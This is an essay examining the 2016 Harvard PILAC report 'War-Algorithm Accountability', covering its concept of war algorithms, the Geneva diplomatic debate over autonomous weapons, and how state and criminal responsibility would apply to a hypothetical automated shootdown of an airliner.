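# "War-Algorithm Accountability" (2016) by Dustin A. Lewis, Gabriella Blum and Naz K. Modirzadeh

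## The report and the debate it entered

*War-Algorithm Accountability* is a briefing report by Dustin A. Lewis, Gabriella Blum and Naz K. Modirzadeh on who should answer for the software that armed forces use to identify targets, navigate, estimate harm and launch attacks. The Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC), where Blum was faculty director, Modirzadeh director and Lewis a senior researcher, published it on 31 August 2016. Earlier writers had mostly treated this as a question about "autonomous weapons". Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh treat it as a question about "war algorithms", by which they mean, roughly, computer code that takes effect through a machine and can operate in armed conflict, whether or not the machine is a weapon. They argue that existing international law already addresses many of the concerns, but that states and individuals rarely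 face consequences under it, so those who want accountability should also pursue less formal kinds of oversight.

The report is long for a briefing, at 244 pages by the count of the law professor Kenneth Anderson (2016), who put the report proper at about 100 in a *Lawfare* post also titled *War-Algorithm Accountability*. Much of the rest is two appendices listing, country by country, what governments said at expert meetings in Geneva in 2015 and 2016. The bibliography has more than 400 sources. The main text covers the technology and state policy, then the fields of international law that might be relevant to war algorithms, including space law and human rights law, and finally an approach to accountability. The authors concentrate on international law because, as PILAC explains, no other body of rules even purports to be both universal and uniform.

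### The law, the forum and the vocabulary

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and they may not launch an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. These rules apply to all weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires its parties to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. The law permits far more killing and destruction in war than in peace, which PILAC gives as a reason why a malfunction or a hack might have much graver consequences in war.

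Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that had 123 parties in 2016. It is a framework convention, so the parties can add protocols on particular weapons. They had adopted five, including one that bans permanently blinding lasers. No other arms-control treaty is open-ended in this way. For the purposes of "War-Algorithm Accountability", the CCW has two drawbacks as a forum. Its parties decide by consensus, so reluctant states can slow it down, and it covers only weapons, not the other things armies do with software.

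In the most common usage, an autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Diplomats often call these lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), while campaigners prefer "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". States had not agreed on a definition by 2016. According to PILAC, conceptions then ranged from an automated component of an existing weapon to a platform that can itself sense, learn and launch attacks. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft has since reported that the CCW group still has no agreed definition.

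Opponents of autonomous weapons most often proposed "meaningful human control" as the standard. About two dozen states had endorsed it by 2016, without settling what it requires. Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, an account of the April 2016 CCW meeting by the coordinator of the campaign for a ban, recorded one attempt to specify its requirements. Richard Moyes, a member of the campaign, told delegates that control requires, among other things, predictable technology, accurate information about the context of use, timely human judgment and a framework for accountability. French diplomats found the phrase vague and also contradictory, since in their view a weapon under meaningful control would not be autonomous. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Jeangène Vilmer (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, thought hardly more precise. The German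 chair then offered "appropriate human involvement", a phrase nobody had used before.

### Ban or regulate

The movement for a ban grew out of a report that Human Rights Watch published in 2012 with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, a body separate from PILAC. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought to ban fully autonomous weapons before any state had fielded them. Its supporters argued that such weapons could never comply with IHL and were therefore unlawful in themselves. They also feared that machines with the power to kill would dehumanise war and make it easier to wage. Many opponents would reject such a weapon on moral grounds even if it complied fully with IHL. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) still bases the case for a ban on ethics as well as law.

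In July 2015, thousands of AI and robotics experts and other scientists added a different argument in an open letter, warning of a global arms race. They called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". That wording is narrower than the Campaign's because it does not cover defensive systems.

Commentators on the other side wanted to rely mainly on existing law. They pointed out that states had already developed extensive rules on life and death in war, and that these rules bind an army whether or not a treaty names the weapon. They also doubted that states would ever agree to a ban, and thought it would be better to work on regulating and monitoring the technology. They worried that a ban would block beneficial uses, because the technology is modular and the same component can serve many purposes.

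Much of this dispute depends on a prediction about whether weapons that do not yet exist will be able to obey IHL. Jeangène Vilmer, who took part in the Geneva meetings and opposes a ban, conceded that neither side can prove the answer. He thought the weapons should be compared with human soldiers, who also break the law. At the 2014 meeting, the law professor Marco Sassòli said that a machine must recognise the wounded as a human being would, not as God would. In 2016, however, Norway's delegation observed that many core rules of IHL presume human judgment in the decision. If so, matching a soldier's error rate might not be enough.

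The reliance on weapons reviews also drew criticism. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered them necessary but insufficient, because much depends on when and where a commander uses the weapon. China called them "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms", and India asked the states that conduct reviews how often they had rejected a weapon.

By August 2016 the CCW had held three informal meetings on the subject. Attendance rose from 87 states in May 2014 to 90 in April 2015 and 94 in April 2016 (95 by Jeangène Vilmer's count). Fourteen states then supported a pre-emptive ban, among them Pakistan, Egypt, Mexico and the Holy See. Jeangène Vilmer remarked that none of the fourteen could build the weapons or foreseeably would, while the states most able to build them opposed a moratorium. States also disagreed about the venue. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the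 lower house of its parliament, that the discussion belonged primarily in the CCW. Several other states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the 2016 recommendations to call the CCW merely "an" appropriate forum, leaving room for others such as the Human Rights Council. The April 2016 meeting ended with a recommendation that the parties "may decide to establish" a formal group of governmental experts that December. They had not yet decided when PILAC published its report.

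Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh acknowledge that much of the discussion was divided between a "ban" side and a "regulate" side, but they call this division overly simplistic. Many contributors fit neither side, and there was no agreement on what would be banned or regulated. At the April 2016 meeting, for example, the Netherlands supported neither a moratorium nor the deployment of weapons that lack meaningful human control. The American scholar Wendell Wallach told delegates there to decide how broad a prohibition should be, not whether to have one. The two positions also overlap in law, because IHL can itself forbid the use of a weapon, so someone who wants only to apply existing rules may still arrive at a prohibition.

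### Five governments' definitions

"War-Algorithm Accountability" looks closely at five states that had developed some of the most elaborate positions: Switzerland, the Netherlands, France, the United States and the United Kingdom. The five governments' statements to the April 2016 meeting, as Wareham and Jeangène Vilmer recorded them, show how far apart their positions were.

| State | What marks out the weapon or policy | Position in April 2016 |
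|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | The system carries out tasks that IHL governs, replacing a human partly or fully in the use of force; it need not be lethal | Too early to separate acceptable from unacceptable systems |
| Netherlands | The system selects and engages targets without any human involvement or control | No deployment without meaningful human control, but no moratorium |
| France | The system moves, adapts to its surroundings and fires on targets it has selected, with no link to the chain of command | A preventive ban is premature |
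| United States | A 2012 Defense Department directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems alike | Designs must allow appropriate levels of human judgment; the directive neither encourages nor prohibits LAWS |
| United Kingdom | The system understands a commander's higher intent and decides for itself how to act on it | No pre-emptive ban |

National definitions differ on whether they cover a ship's gun that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile by itself while the crew supervises. The Swiss wording seems to include it, since the machine replaces a human in part of the targeting process. The French definition does not, because France excluded supervised and merely automatic systems. The British definition also leaves it out, as the British delegation said that existing highly automated weapons should not be part of the discussion. The American directive's rule on human judgment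 applies to the gun whether it is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous.

Even within the Netherlands, official usage shifted. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), two official advisory bodies, the AIV and the CAVV, defined an AWS as a weapon that humans decide to deploy, that then attacks targets matching preset criteria, and that nobody can stop once the attack is under way. The two bodies considered meaningful human control essential in every case, and such a weapon can still meet that requirement because people make crucial decisions before deploying it. In March 2016 the foreign and defence ministries said that autonomous weapons would have a role in the Dutch armed forces "now and in the future". A month later Dutch diplomats in Geneva said that lethal autonomous weapons systems do not exist. The two statements are compatible only because the diplomats meant a machine free of all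 human control.

France and the United Kingdom described autonomous weapons as so independent that, by their own account, such weapons might never exist, because no commander would want them. A rule limited to those weapons would constrain almost nobody. Egypt's delegation asked why, if everyone agrees that these systems do not exist, it is difficult to ban them first. The United Kingdom answered that it is "too soon to ban something we cannot define".

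### Weapons already in service

To ground a largely theoretical debate, "War-Algorithm Accountability" also describes existing hardware. The authors' own summary, *Accountability for Algorithmic Autonomy in War* (Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh, 2016), puts the number at over three dozen weapons, weapon systems and platforms. The report includes each one because certain commentators had characterised it as an autonomous weapon. The catalogue is therefore evidence of how widely people applied the label, but it does not establish that each item deserves it.

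Later surveys describe the types of machine at issue. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts existing systems into air defences, active protection systems (which shield vehicles from incoming fire), robotic sentry weapons, guided munitions and loitering weapons (which wait over an area until they find a target). According to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), states have for decades fielded systems with autonomous functions, such as the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and Harpy-class loitering munitions.

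This is hard to reconcile with the April 2016 meeting, where at least sixteen governments affirmed that lethal autonomous weapons systems did not exist. Pakistan and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts, contested the draft language about a common understanding, and the committee maintained that several states were developing such systems. The ICRC saw the older defensive systems as the likely basis for later ones and asked states to explain how people control them. Jeangène Vilmer doubted that the most advanced militaries would say much about their missile defences. He also noted that a remotely piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous one would have different software but the same casing, so an adversary could hardly tell which it faced. The example supports PILAC's approach as much as his own, because a classification by type of weapon will miss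 a difference that lies in the code.

### Why legal analysis had stalled

Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh trace the impasse to two interlocking causes, the first of which is technical complexity. PILAC concedes that most IHL lawyers could not give the specifications of a combat vehicle or a surveillance system either. Usually that matters little, because a first analysis consists of finding the relevant rule and applying it to the circumstances. A lawyer can ask whether the shelling of a village was excessive without knowing how the gun works. But no general legal analysis of AWS can begin until someone settles which systems are under discussion, because one person may mean a component of a missile-defence gun and another a machine that learns and attacks on its own.

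The other cause is disagreement about the subject. Some discussed "lethal autonomous robots", others autonomous weapons in general, and others "intelligent partnerships" between people and computers. States had also not settled whether to include machines that guard detainees, treat the wounded or deliver aid. In the conclusion to the full text, PILAC adds that governments were unwilling to share closely held military technology, and that nobody knew which states would gain most from it or for how long. PILAC expected that uncertainty to keep hampering negotiations, as it had in cyber warfare.

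The lack of agreed definitions need not prevent a treaty, however. Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian expert, told the April 2016 meeting that negotiators usually define a weapon at the end of the talks, though Brazil's delegation pointed out that earlier bans concerned weapons whose effects everyone knew. Some of the confusion was also deliberate, or at least convenient, and clearer terms will not remove the conflict of interest behind it. India called the proposed definitions "self-serving", and campaigners suspected that the states insisting on a definition first wanted to block discussion. The report's point about legal analysis is harder to dispute, since a lawyer cannot apply a rule to an object that nobody has identified. In an October 2016 interview, PHAP's *War algorithms and international law*, Lewis said that he, Blum and Modirzadeh wanted to examine the technical ingredients first, to find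 out what can be regulated, and then use the answer to work out what should be.

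## What counts as a war algorithm

PILAC defines a war algorithm as any algorithm that is "expressed in computer code", "effectuated through a constructed system" and "capable of operating in relation to armed conflict". The definition does not mention weapons or autonomy, the two ideas the Geneva debate had centered on.

### The three conditions

An algorithm is a sequence of instructions for solving a problem. People can carry one out with pencil and paper, so requiring a war algorithm to be written in computer code excludes much of what armies do by fixed procedure. The requirement covers all kinds of programs, from a routine that programmers wrote line by line decades ago to a system that has learned from data and whose choices people may struggle to anticipate. PILAC worries most about learning systems, because they strain legal concepts such as control and foreseeability.

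A constructed system is the man-made object through which the code takes effect. PILAC's examples are stationary turrets, missile systems, and vehicles on land, at sea or in the air, with or without a crew. Lewis told PHAP, an association of humanitarian professionals, that the term let him and his co-authors avoid deciding what counts as a robot. The term was apparently meant to cover more than weapons and vehicles, because PILAC's conclusion also lists war algorithms "on the horizon", taken from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department. One would detect intrusions hidden in the traffic of commercial sensor networks. Another would generate strategic options from masses of data, including social media. Neither needs any hardware beyond a computer. If an ordinary server counts as a constructed system, the requirement excludes almost nothing, since every program runs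 on a machine that somebody made.

The link to armed conflict is also loose, because the code need only be capable of operating in relation to it. Lewis told the magazine Inverse that code can qualify even if nobody designed it for war (Margolin, *War Algorithms Will Save Lives Unless They Kill Us All*). This fits PILAC's observation that much of the technology begins in companies and universities and can serve both civilian and military ends. The phrase "in relation to" also covers more than combat. Lewis's examples for PHAP include guarding and transporting detainees and controlling crowds in occupied territory.

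### A broad and a narrow reading

The definition does not require autonomy, but PILAC describes Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh's "foundational technological concern" in terms of it. They worry that a constructed system might be able to help make and carry out a choice of a war algorithm "without further human intervention", a phrase that comes almost unchanged from the common definition of an autonomous weapon.

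Lewis's explanation in Inverse makes this concern part of the definition. It describes the constructed system as a "manufactured platform" that gathers information and helps make a choice that is at least partly algorithmic. Margolin adds, in her own words, that such a platform needs no human intervention to decide. But Lewis says in the same article that the algorithms cut across all the systems, "whether you identify them as autonomous or not".

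The definition therefore has two readings. The broad one covers any code that meets the three conditions, however closely a person directs it. The narrow one also requires that the system be able to help make and carry out a choice by itself.

Six cases illustrate the difference. Lewis and PILAC give the missile interceptor, telesurgery and aid-allocation software as examples. They mention self-driving cars only to illustrate advances in technology and the power of algorithms in everyday life, and do not call them war algorithms. The paper checklist and the target-ranking tool are not their examples.

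| Case | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's missile interceptor | Yes | Yes, if it can detect a missile and fire by itself |
| Telesurgery, in which a distant surgeon operates through a robot | Yes | Probably not, because the surgeon directs the operation |
| Software that allocates food, water and shelter | Yes | Only if it can put an allocation into effect without approval |
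| A civilian self-driving car | Yes, if the code could also drive in a war | Yes, on the same condition |
| A targeting checklist on paper | No, because there is no code | No, for the same reason |
| A tool that ranks targets for a human to approve | Yes | Unclear, because it helps make the choice but a person carries it out |

The software in a missile interceptor clearly counts as a war algorithm. In Lewis's scenario, a missile is approaching a ship, and software uses readings from several detectors to identify it as a missile and work out how to stop it. Christopher Ford, a military professor at the US Naval War College, told Margolin that the Phalanx gun could engage four or five missiles in half a second, without an operator looking at each one.

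Telesurgery is good evidence for the broad reading of the term. A physician operates from a distance and still makes the choices, but Lewis cited telesurgery to PHAP as a reason humanitarian work might come to depend on "developing and using war algorithms".

The narrow reading requires autonomy, so it excludes software that people direct closely, but it still covers autonomous software that has nothing to do with war. A self-driving car already steers without human intervention, and the same code could presumably steer an ammunition truck. The car's software would then be a war algorithm on either reading, even in a family car that never leaves a peaceful city. Excluding it would take a stricter test than capability, such as actual use by a party to a conflict.

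A checklist casts doubt on the requirement that a war algorithm be expressed in computer code. Suppose an officer works through a printed list of questions before approving an attack, and the army then puts the same questions into a simple tablet application. Read broadly, the definition covers the application but not the printed list, even though the officer has the same legal duties and understands the procedure equally well in both cases. Code begins to matter legally when it does something the officer cannot follow or has no time to check.

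The definition's wording and most of the authors' examples favour the broad reading, but their stated worries concern a smaller group of systems. The broad definition is compatible with these worries if it sets the limits of the subject and the concern about human intervention shows what deserves attention first. PILAC's account of the "current crux" supports this interpretation, because it singles out technologies that can learn, whose choices people may find hard to understand, or that people see as replacing human judgment.

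### The argument for a new unit

The case for replacing "autonomous weapon systems" with "war algorithms" runs through several passages of the report. Put in order, its premises are these:

1. Lawyers cannot apply the law to an object until someone has classified it.
2. States disagree about what an autonomous weapon system is.
3. Algorithms in computer code underlie nearly everything that people call by that name.
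4. The technology is modular, and it also serves functions other than weapons.

The authors conclude that the algorithm is the better unit for analysis and possible regulation.

The claim that states disagree was true in 2016, as their statements in Geneva showed, but it is less true now. By December 2025 the CCW's group of governmental experts had provisionally agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). The ICRC (2026) called the version in the group's draft report a "workable and principled definition" and urged states not to weaken it. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*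 (2026) that 128 countries backed the text.

People still disagree about what the agreed wording covers. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find no broadly agreed view among scholars, governments and international bodies. They object that the experts' text, which covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", is far too broad. An interceptor built only to destroy missiles might qualify, because debris can fall on an inhabited area. The text is also not yet binding. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the CCW's parties agreed in November 2026 only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

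PILAC describes algorithms as a key ingredient, perhaps the key ingredient, of what "most people and states" discuss as autonomous weapons. The qualification is necessary because, as Lundgren and Wood point out, the standard definition includes purely mechanical devices and even landmines, and a mine with a simple pressure fuse contains no code. Switching the focus from autonomous weapons to war algorithms would therefore exclude some weapons as well as add other software. The loss may be tolerable, because separate treaties already deal with mines.

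The strongest argument for focusing on algorithms rather than weapons is modularity. Lewis told Margolin that a focus on weapons could hide how readily armies adapt the same technology to different tasks, from attacking a target to providing medical care or handling a captive. An agreement about weapons would not cover those other uses, even where a mistake could kill a patient or keep the wrong person in detention. But modularity also makes algorithms harder to regulate. If the same image-recognition software can find tanks for an army and tractors for a farmer, a rule that applies to the software regardless of its use affects both.

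Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without more argument. A shared component is not enough to decide where to draw a legal line. Anti-personnel mines and quarry charges both contain explosives, but states banned the mines because their victims set them off. The broad reading also makes classification harder, because it may include most of the software in a modern headquarters, even spreadsheets. "War algorithm" covers a wider range of things than "autonomous weapon system" did, so a lawyer given only the term has no better idea which rule to apply.

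But a definition may be useful without drawing that line. Lundgren and Wood recommend a base definition to which people add terms for a particular system or purpose. The base should not prejudge later debates, depend on whether the thing exists yet, or tie the technology to one use. For example, they argue that if "autonomy" meant learning in real time, autonomous weapons would almost certainly fail the testing that armed forces must carry out before fielding them, so the definition would settle the debate in advance. The broad reading of "war algorithm" does well by these standards, but it needs added terms, such as "selects human targets" or "changes its behaviour after activation", before it can support a rule.

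### Ford, Crootof and Lewis's answer

Ford saw no problem with algorithms as such, which armed forces have used for decades. "The algorithm is just a computer program," he told Margolin, speaking for himself and not for the Naval War College. He thought the questions begin when a machine learns what the enemy looks like.

This is a serious objection to the broad reading, but it comes close to PILAC's own view of what matters most. It also leaves out some harmful systems. A program that follows fixed rules and has learned nothing can still misidentify an airliner or fire where its designers never expected civilians. Learning systems also differ from one another. Engineers can train a system, freeze it and test that version before deployment, but a system that keeps learning during an attack may no longer behave as it did in the tests.

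Rebecca Crootof, then a lecturer at Yale Law School, proposed a separate legal category for autonomous weapons. The law regulates weapons through their design, because they cannot act on their own, and combatants through training and punishment, because they can choose whether to obey the law. On Crootof's account, an autonomous weapon fits neither model, because it makes independent decisions but threats of punishment cannot deter it. It may also lose its autonomy when someone flips a switch or a hacker takes control. She therefore wanted rules for both its design and its behaviour. She also noted that such a weapon might be malicious code with no physical body.

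Crootof's proposal gives a reason why existing rules might not fit, which the concept of a war algorithm alone does not. But it requires first deciding which weapons are autonomous, and PILAC thought the discussion had stalled on that question. It would also not address software for detention or medical care. And it depends on the idea that the machine decides. The ICRC rejects that idea in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. It argues that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, so autonomous weapons remain weapons and people remain accountable for them.

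Lewis's remarks to Margolin contain an answer to both critics. He says that the term has no settled meaning in law or engineering, and that he, Blum and Modirzadeh proposed it to pick out technology for scrutiny. The question of what to regulate or ban comes later. Ford's proposal to draw the line at learning and Crootof's separate category could both be considered then.

The answer rebuts the complaint that the concept is too broad to be a legal category, because Lewis never offered it as one. But it weakens the argument for replacement. If lawyers cannot begin until someone classifies the object, they cannot begin with a concept that postpones the classification. PILAC's own legal survey reflects this, since much of it still deals with autonomous weapons, the subject that states and commentators had actually discussed.

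### Weapons and decision-support systems

The ICRC's current definition is much narrower. Its position paper keeps the common definition of an autonomous weapon and explains what "without human intervention" means. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors detect heat, movement, shape or another signal, and it strikes when the signal matches a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The definition covers mines, certain loitering munitions and the close-in guns that protect ships. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in locking on to a target that a person has already chosen.

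Of the six cases above, only the ship's interceptor meets this definition. Unlike PILAC, the ICRC gives a reason for its definition's boundary. The user of such a weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where, and so must judge whether every possible strike would be lawful before activating it. This reasoning supports specific ICRC proposals, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on how long and over what area the others may operate. However, the ICRC paper does not address accountability, which is PILAC's main subject.

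"War-Algorithm Accountability" also excludes decision-support systems, the computerised tools that help people decide. These systems have since become a separate subject of study, and they are the best reason to look beyond weapons. A tool that ranks targets doesn't fire at them, but if an officer approves its top-ranked target after a few seconds, the software may have contributed more to the choice than the officer did.

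Sari (2026) argues that target selection, as military doctrine understands it, has several stages in which people apply operational, legal and other criteria to narrow a pool of candidates. On this view, neither the identification nor the selection of targets is fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous system. By the same reasoning, a ranking tool that reduces 200 candidates to ten has performed part of the selection, whoever approves the strike. The tool could therefore satisfy even the narrow reading, which requires only that a system "help make" a choice, provided that it also feeds a network that carries the choice out. PILAC evidently meant to include such software, because its list of coming war algorithms contains a system that continuously plans air operations and generates options.

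The ICRC still has a sound reason to treat decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons. A person who approves a name on a list knows the target before the attack and can investigate it, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon usually does not know the specific target in advance. How much this difference protects civilians depends on whether the person has the time, information and authority to reject the recommendation. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* finds a gap between practice and claims that decision-support systems make attacks more precise and lawful. It proposes building accountability into a system's design, its integration into targeting and its legal review. That resembles PILAC's interest in everyone who exercises power over the design, development or use of an algorithm.

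Neither a resemblance of this kind nor a shared vocabulary shows that PILAC influenced the later work. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2021) also prefers the term "algorithms", arguing that debates about defence confuse technologies with military capabilities. But it traces the current use of "algorithmic warfare" to Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme. The Pentagon set up an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team in April 2017, eight months after PILAC published its report. When Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2017) described the initiative that June in *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team*, the Pentagon was waiting for Congress to transfer $70 million to the team.

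## Legal responsibility of states and individuals

### The law that already applies

No branch of international law deals only with war algorithms, so PILAC surveys the existing fields that might apply. The law on resort to force (*jus ad bellum*) determines when one state may use force against another, and it would matter if an automated system fired across a border in peacetime. IHL governs how wars are fought. Human rights law still applies during a war, notably to people in detention, although lawyers dispute how it fits with IHL. International criminal law makes individuals liable for war crimes and other grave offences. Space law may apply to software on satellites. PILAC also lists arms-transfer law, which restricts states from exporting weapons to buyers who would misuse them.

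PILAC also looked for an emerging rule of customary law specific to autonomous weapons and found none, "at least not yet". Customary law binds states without a treaty. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice and do so because they believe the law obliges them to, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. A customary ban would therefore require states to forgo these weapons out of a sense of legal duty rather than because the technology is unreliable.

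The positions that states took in 2016 support PILAC's finding. The fourteen calls for a ban are weak evidence of an existing duty, because a state that asks for a new ban may not think one already binds it. Many governments also denied that the weapons existed, so there was little conduct from which to infer a practice.

General rules still apply where no specific rule exists. The SIPRI study *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) lists the main duties that IHL places on states, such as distinguishing civilians from combatants and taking precautions in attack. These duties bind every state as custom, except the duty to review new weapons, which binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I. In 2019 the CCW's group of governmental experts also agreed on non-binding principles, including that IHL applies fully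 to autonomous weapons and that humans must retain responsibility because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine.

### State responsibility in five steps

PILAC divides state responsibility into five steps: establish what the rule requires, identify a breach, attribute the breach to a state, consider any excuses, and impose a remedy. Boutin observes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that scholars have paid less attention to state responsibility than to the guilt of individuals. The standard source on state responsibility is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as a statement of customary law. They make a state responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including, according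 to the journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), acts involving AI.

A hypothetical case, which is not PILAC's own, illustrates the difficulties. States A and B are at war. A's army operates an air-defence battery whose algorithm classifies aircraft from radar data and fires without human approval. The battery classifies an airliner from neutral state C as a bomber and shoots it down, killing 150 people, although nobody in A's army wanted to attack civilians.

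C must first identify the rules A may have broken. The principle of distinction forbids directing attacks against civilians. The principle of precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The proportionality rule is less useful to C because it concerns the civilian harm an attacker expects, and A expected none.

Breach is the hardest step. The Commission's articles do not require fault, so whether fault is needed depends on the rule in question, and lawyers disagree about whether the rule of distinction prohibits only deliberate attacks on civilians. If it does, an attack based on an honest misclassification does not violate it, although a reckless attack might still count as indiscriminate. C has a better argument under the duty to take precautions. If A could have compared its radar tracks with civil flight plans and did not, it probably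 failed to do everything feasible to verify its target.

Suppose instead that A made every feasible check and a rare fault still occurred. Bo and colleagues quote two governments on malfunctions. The United States told the CCW experts in 2021 that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland wrote in 2017 that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and resulting harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including through malfunctions. The statements suggest different answers but do not quite contradict each other, because Switzerland refers to *unlawful* acts and does not settle whether a malfunction makes an otherwise careful attack unlawful.

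A may also have broken the law long before the airliner took off. A party to Additional Protocol I that never reviewed the battery has breached the protocol even if the battery never hits a civilian, since a breach need not cause damage. But Bo and colleagues find few, if any, agreed international standards for conducting a review, so it would be hard to prove that a careless one was unlawful.

Attribution is easier. Under Article 4 of the Commission's articles, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, is the conduct of the state. Article 7 extends this to soldiers who exceed their orders while acting in their official capacity. The private company that wrote the software is not normally an organ, and under Article 8 its conduct counts as A's only if it acted on A's instructions or under A's direction or control. C can usually avoid that question by relying on the conduct of A's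 own officials, who chose the battery, tested it and switched it on. This also answers the worry that a state cannot be responsible for a machine's actions.

A could plead force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to comply with the law. The plea would probably fail, because Article 23 excludes it for a state that caused the situation or accepted the risk of it, and A chose to let software fire without approval. Self-defence might justify A's war against B, but A must still comply with IHL.

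If C establishes a breach, A must make full reparation, for example by compensating C for the deaths and the aircraft. A must also end any continuing breach and, if circumstances require, give assurances that it will not repeat the breach. These remedies can be hard to obtain because international courts generally need both states' consent to hear a case. After the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, so the court never decided whether the attack was unlawful.

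### The commander and the developer

A state can be responsible for the airliner without anyone being guilty of a crime, because only serious violations of IHL are war crimes. In PILAC's outline of individual responsibility, a prosecutor must establish that someone committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, which means proving a prohibited act (the material element) and a guilty state of mind (the mental element). The court then considers any justification or excuse and, if it convicts, passes sentence.

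Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires the accused to have intentionally directed an attack against them. A commander who put the battery into automatic mode expecting it to hit bombers had no such intent. The Statute also treats a consequence as intended if the accused knew it would occur "in the ordinary course of events", but the court has interpreted this to mean virtual certainty, so knowing that the software makes occasional mistakes would not be enough.

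Recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk, is a disputed basis for criminal liability. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for the crime of attacking civilians. Bo and colleagues expect the unpredictability of autonomous weapons to revive the debate.

Commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. This doctrine does not help here, because no member of the crew intended to kill civilians either, so no subordinate committed a crime. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, propose that judges recognise "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators". They write about decision-support systems and prefer this adaptation to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Their proposal would let prosecutors charge the commander,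 but a subordinate's crime normally includes a guilty mind, and a court would have to explain what replaces it when the subordinate is software. A judge who invented the answer at trial might also convict someone of an act that was not a crime when they committed it.

The developer is further from the attack. Suppose an engineer trained the classifier two years earlier on data that contained too few airliners. This may be negligence, but it is not an intention to attack civilians. A prosecutor would also have to connect the engineer's work to the deaths. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo expects courts to ask what the developer could foresee. She adds that some AI methods are so opaque that it may be impossible to apply any test of causation.

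Small changes to the facts alter the outcome for the state and the individual in different ways:

| What happened before the launch | Responsibility of state A | Criminal liability |
|---|---|---|
| The army made every feasible check, but a rare fault occurred | Disputed | None |
| The army could have checked civil flight data but never did | Probable, for failing to take precautions | Unlikely, because carelessness is not intent |
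| The commander knew of repeated false alarms near a civil air route and left the battery on automatic | Probable | Depends on whether the court accepts recklessness |
| The developer hid failed tests from the army | Depends on what the army should have discovered | No war crime without intent; national law may offer other charges |
| The commander set the battery to fire on airliners | Clear | War crime by the commander |

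### How learning systems strain the law

PILAC argues that some algorithms, especially those that learn, seem to challenge four concepts the law relies on: attribution, control, foreseeability and reconstructability. The airliner case becomes harder on all four counts if the battery keeps adjusting its classifier to the aircraft it observes.

Connecting an outcome to someone's conduct (attribution in the broad sense) becomes harder because many people shape what the battery does. Programmers choose the method, workers label the training data, and officers decide where to place the battery and when to activate it. This may not matter much for state responsibility, since A answers for all its officials together, but a criminal court has to identify a specific person and what that person did.

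The crew can switch the battery off, but this may not give them control in practice if they have only seconds to notice that the display has wrongly identified something as a bomber.

Errors are hard to foresee because, as Bo points out, a model's accuracy on one test sample does not necessarily indicate how it will perform in new circumstances, which war constantly produces. Continued learning adds to the uncertainty. The commander can then say truthfully that nobody could have predicted this error, which is a good defence to a charge of intentional killing. It is a much weaker defence to the claim that A took too few precautions, because officers who know that they cannot predict a weapon's behaviour have a reason not to leave it on automatic near an air route.

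Reconstructability is the ability to establish afterwards what happened and why. Investigators would need the exact version of the classifier that ran that night, the radar data and a record of what the crew saw. If the army has overwritten that version, they may never learn why the system classified the airliner as a bomber. But Bo and colleagues note that digital logs and audits might make it easier to trace a decision back to the people involved. A soldier's memory provides no comparable record. How much harder learning systems make reconstruction therefore depends partly on what armies require their suppliers to record and keep.

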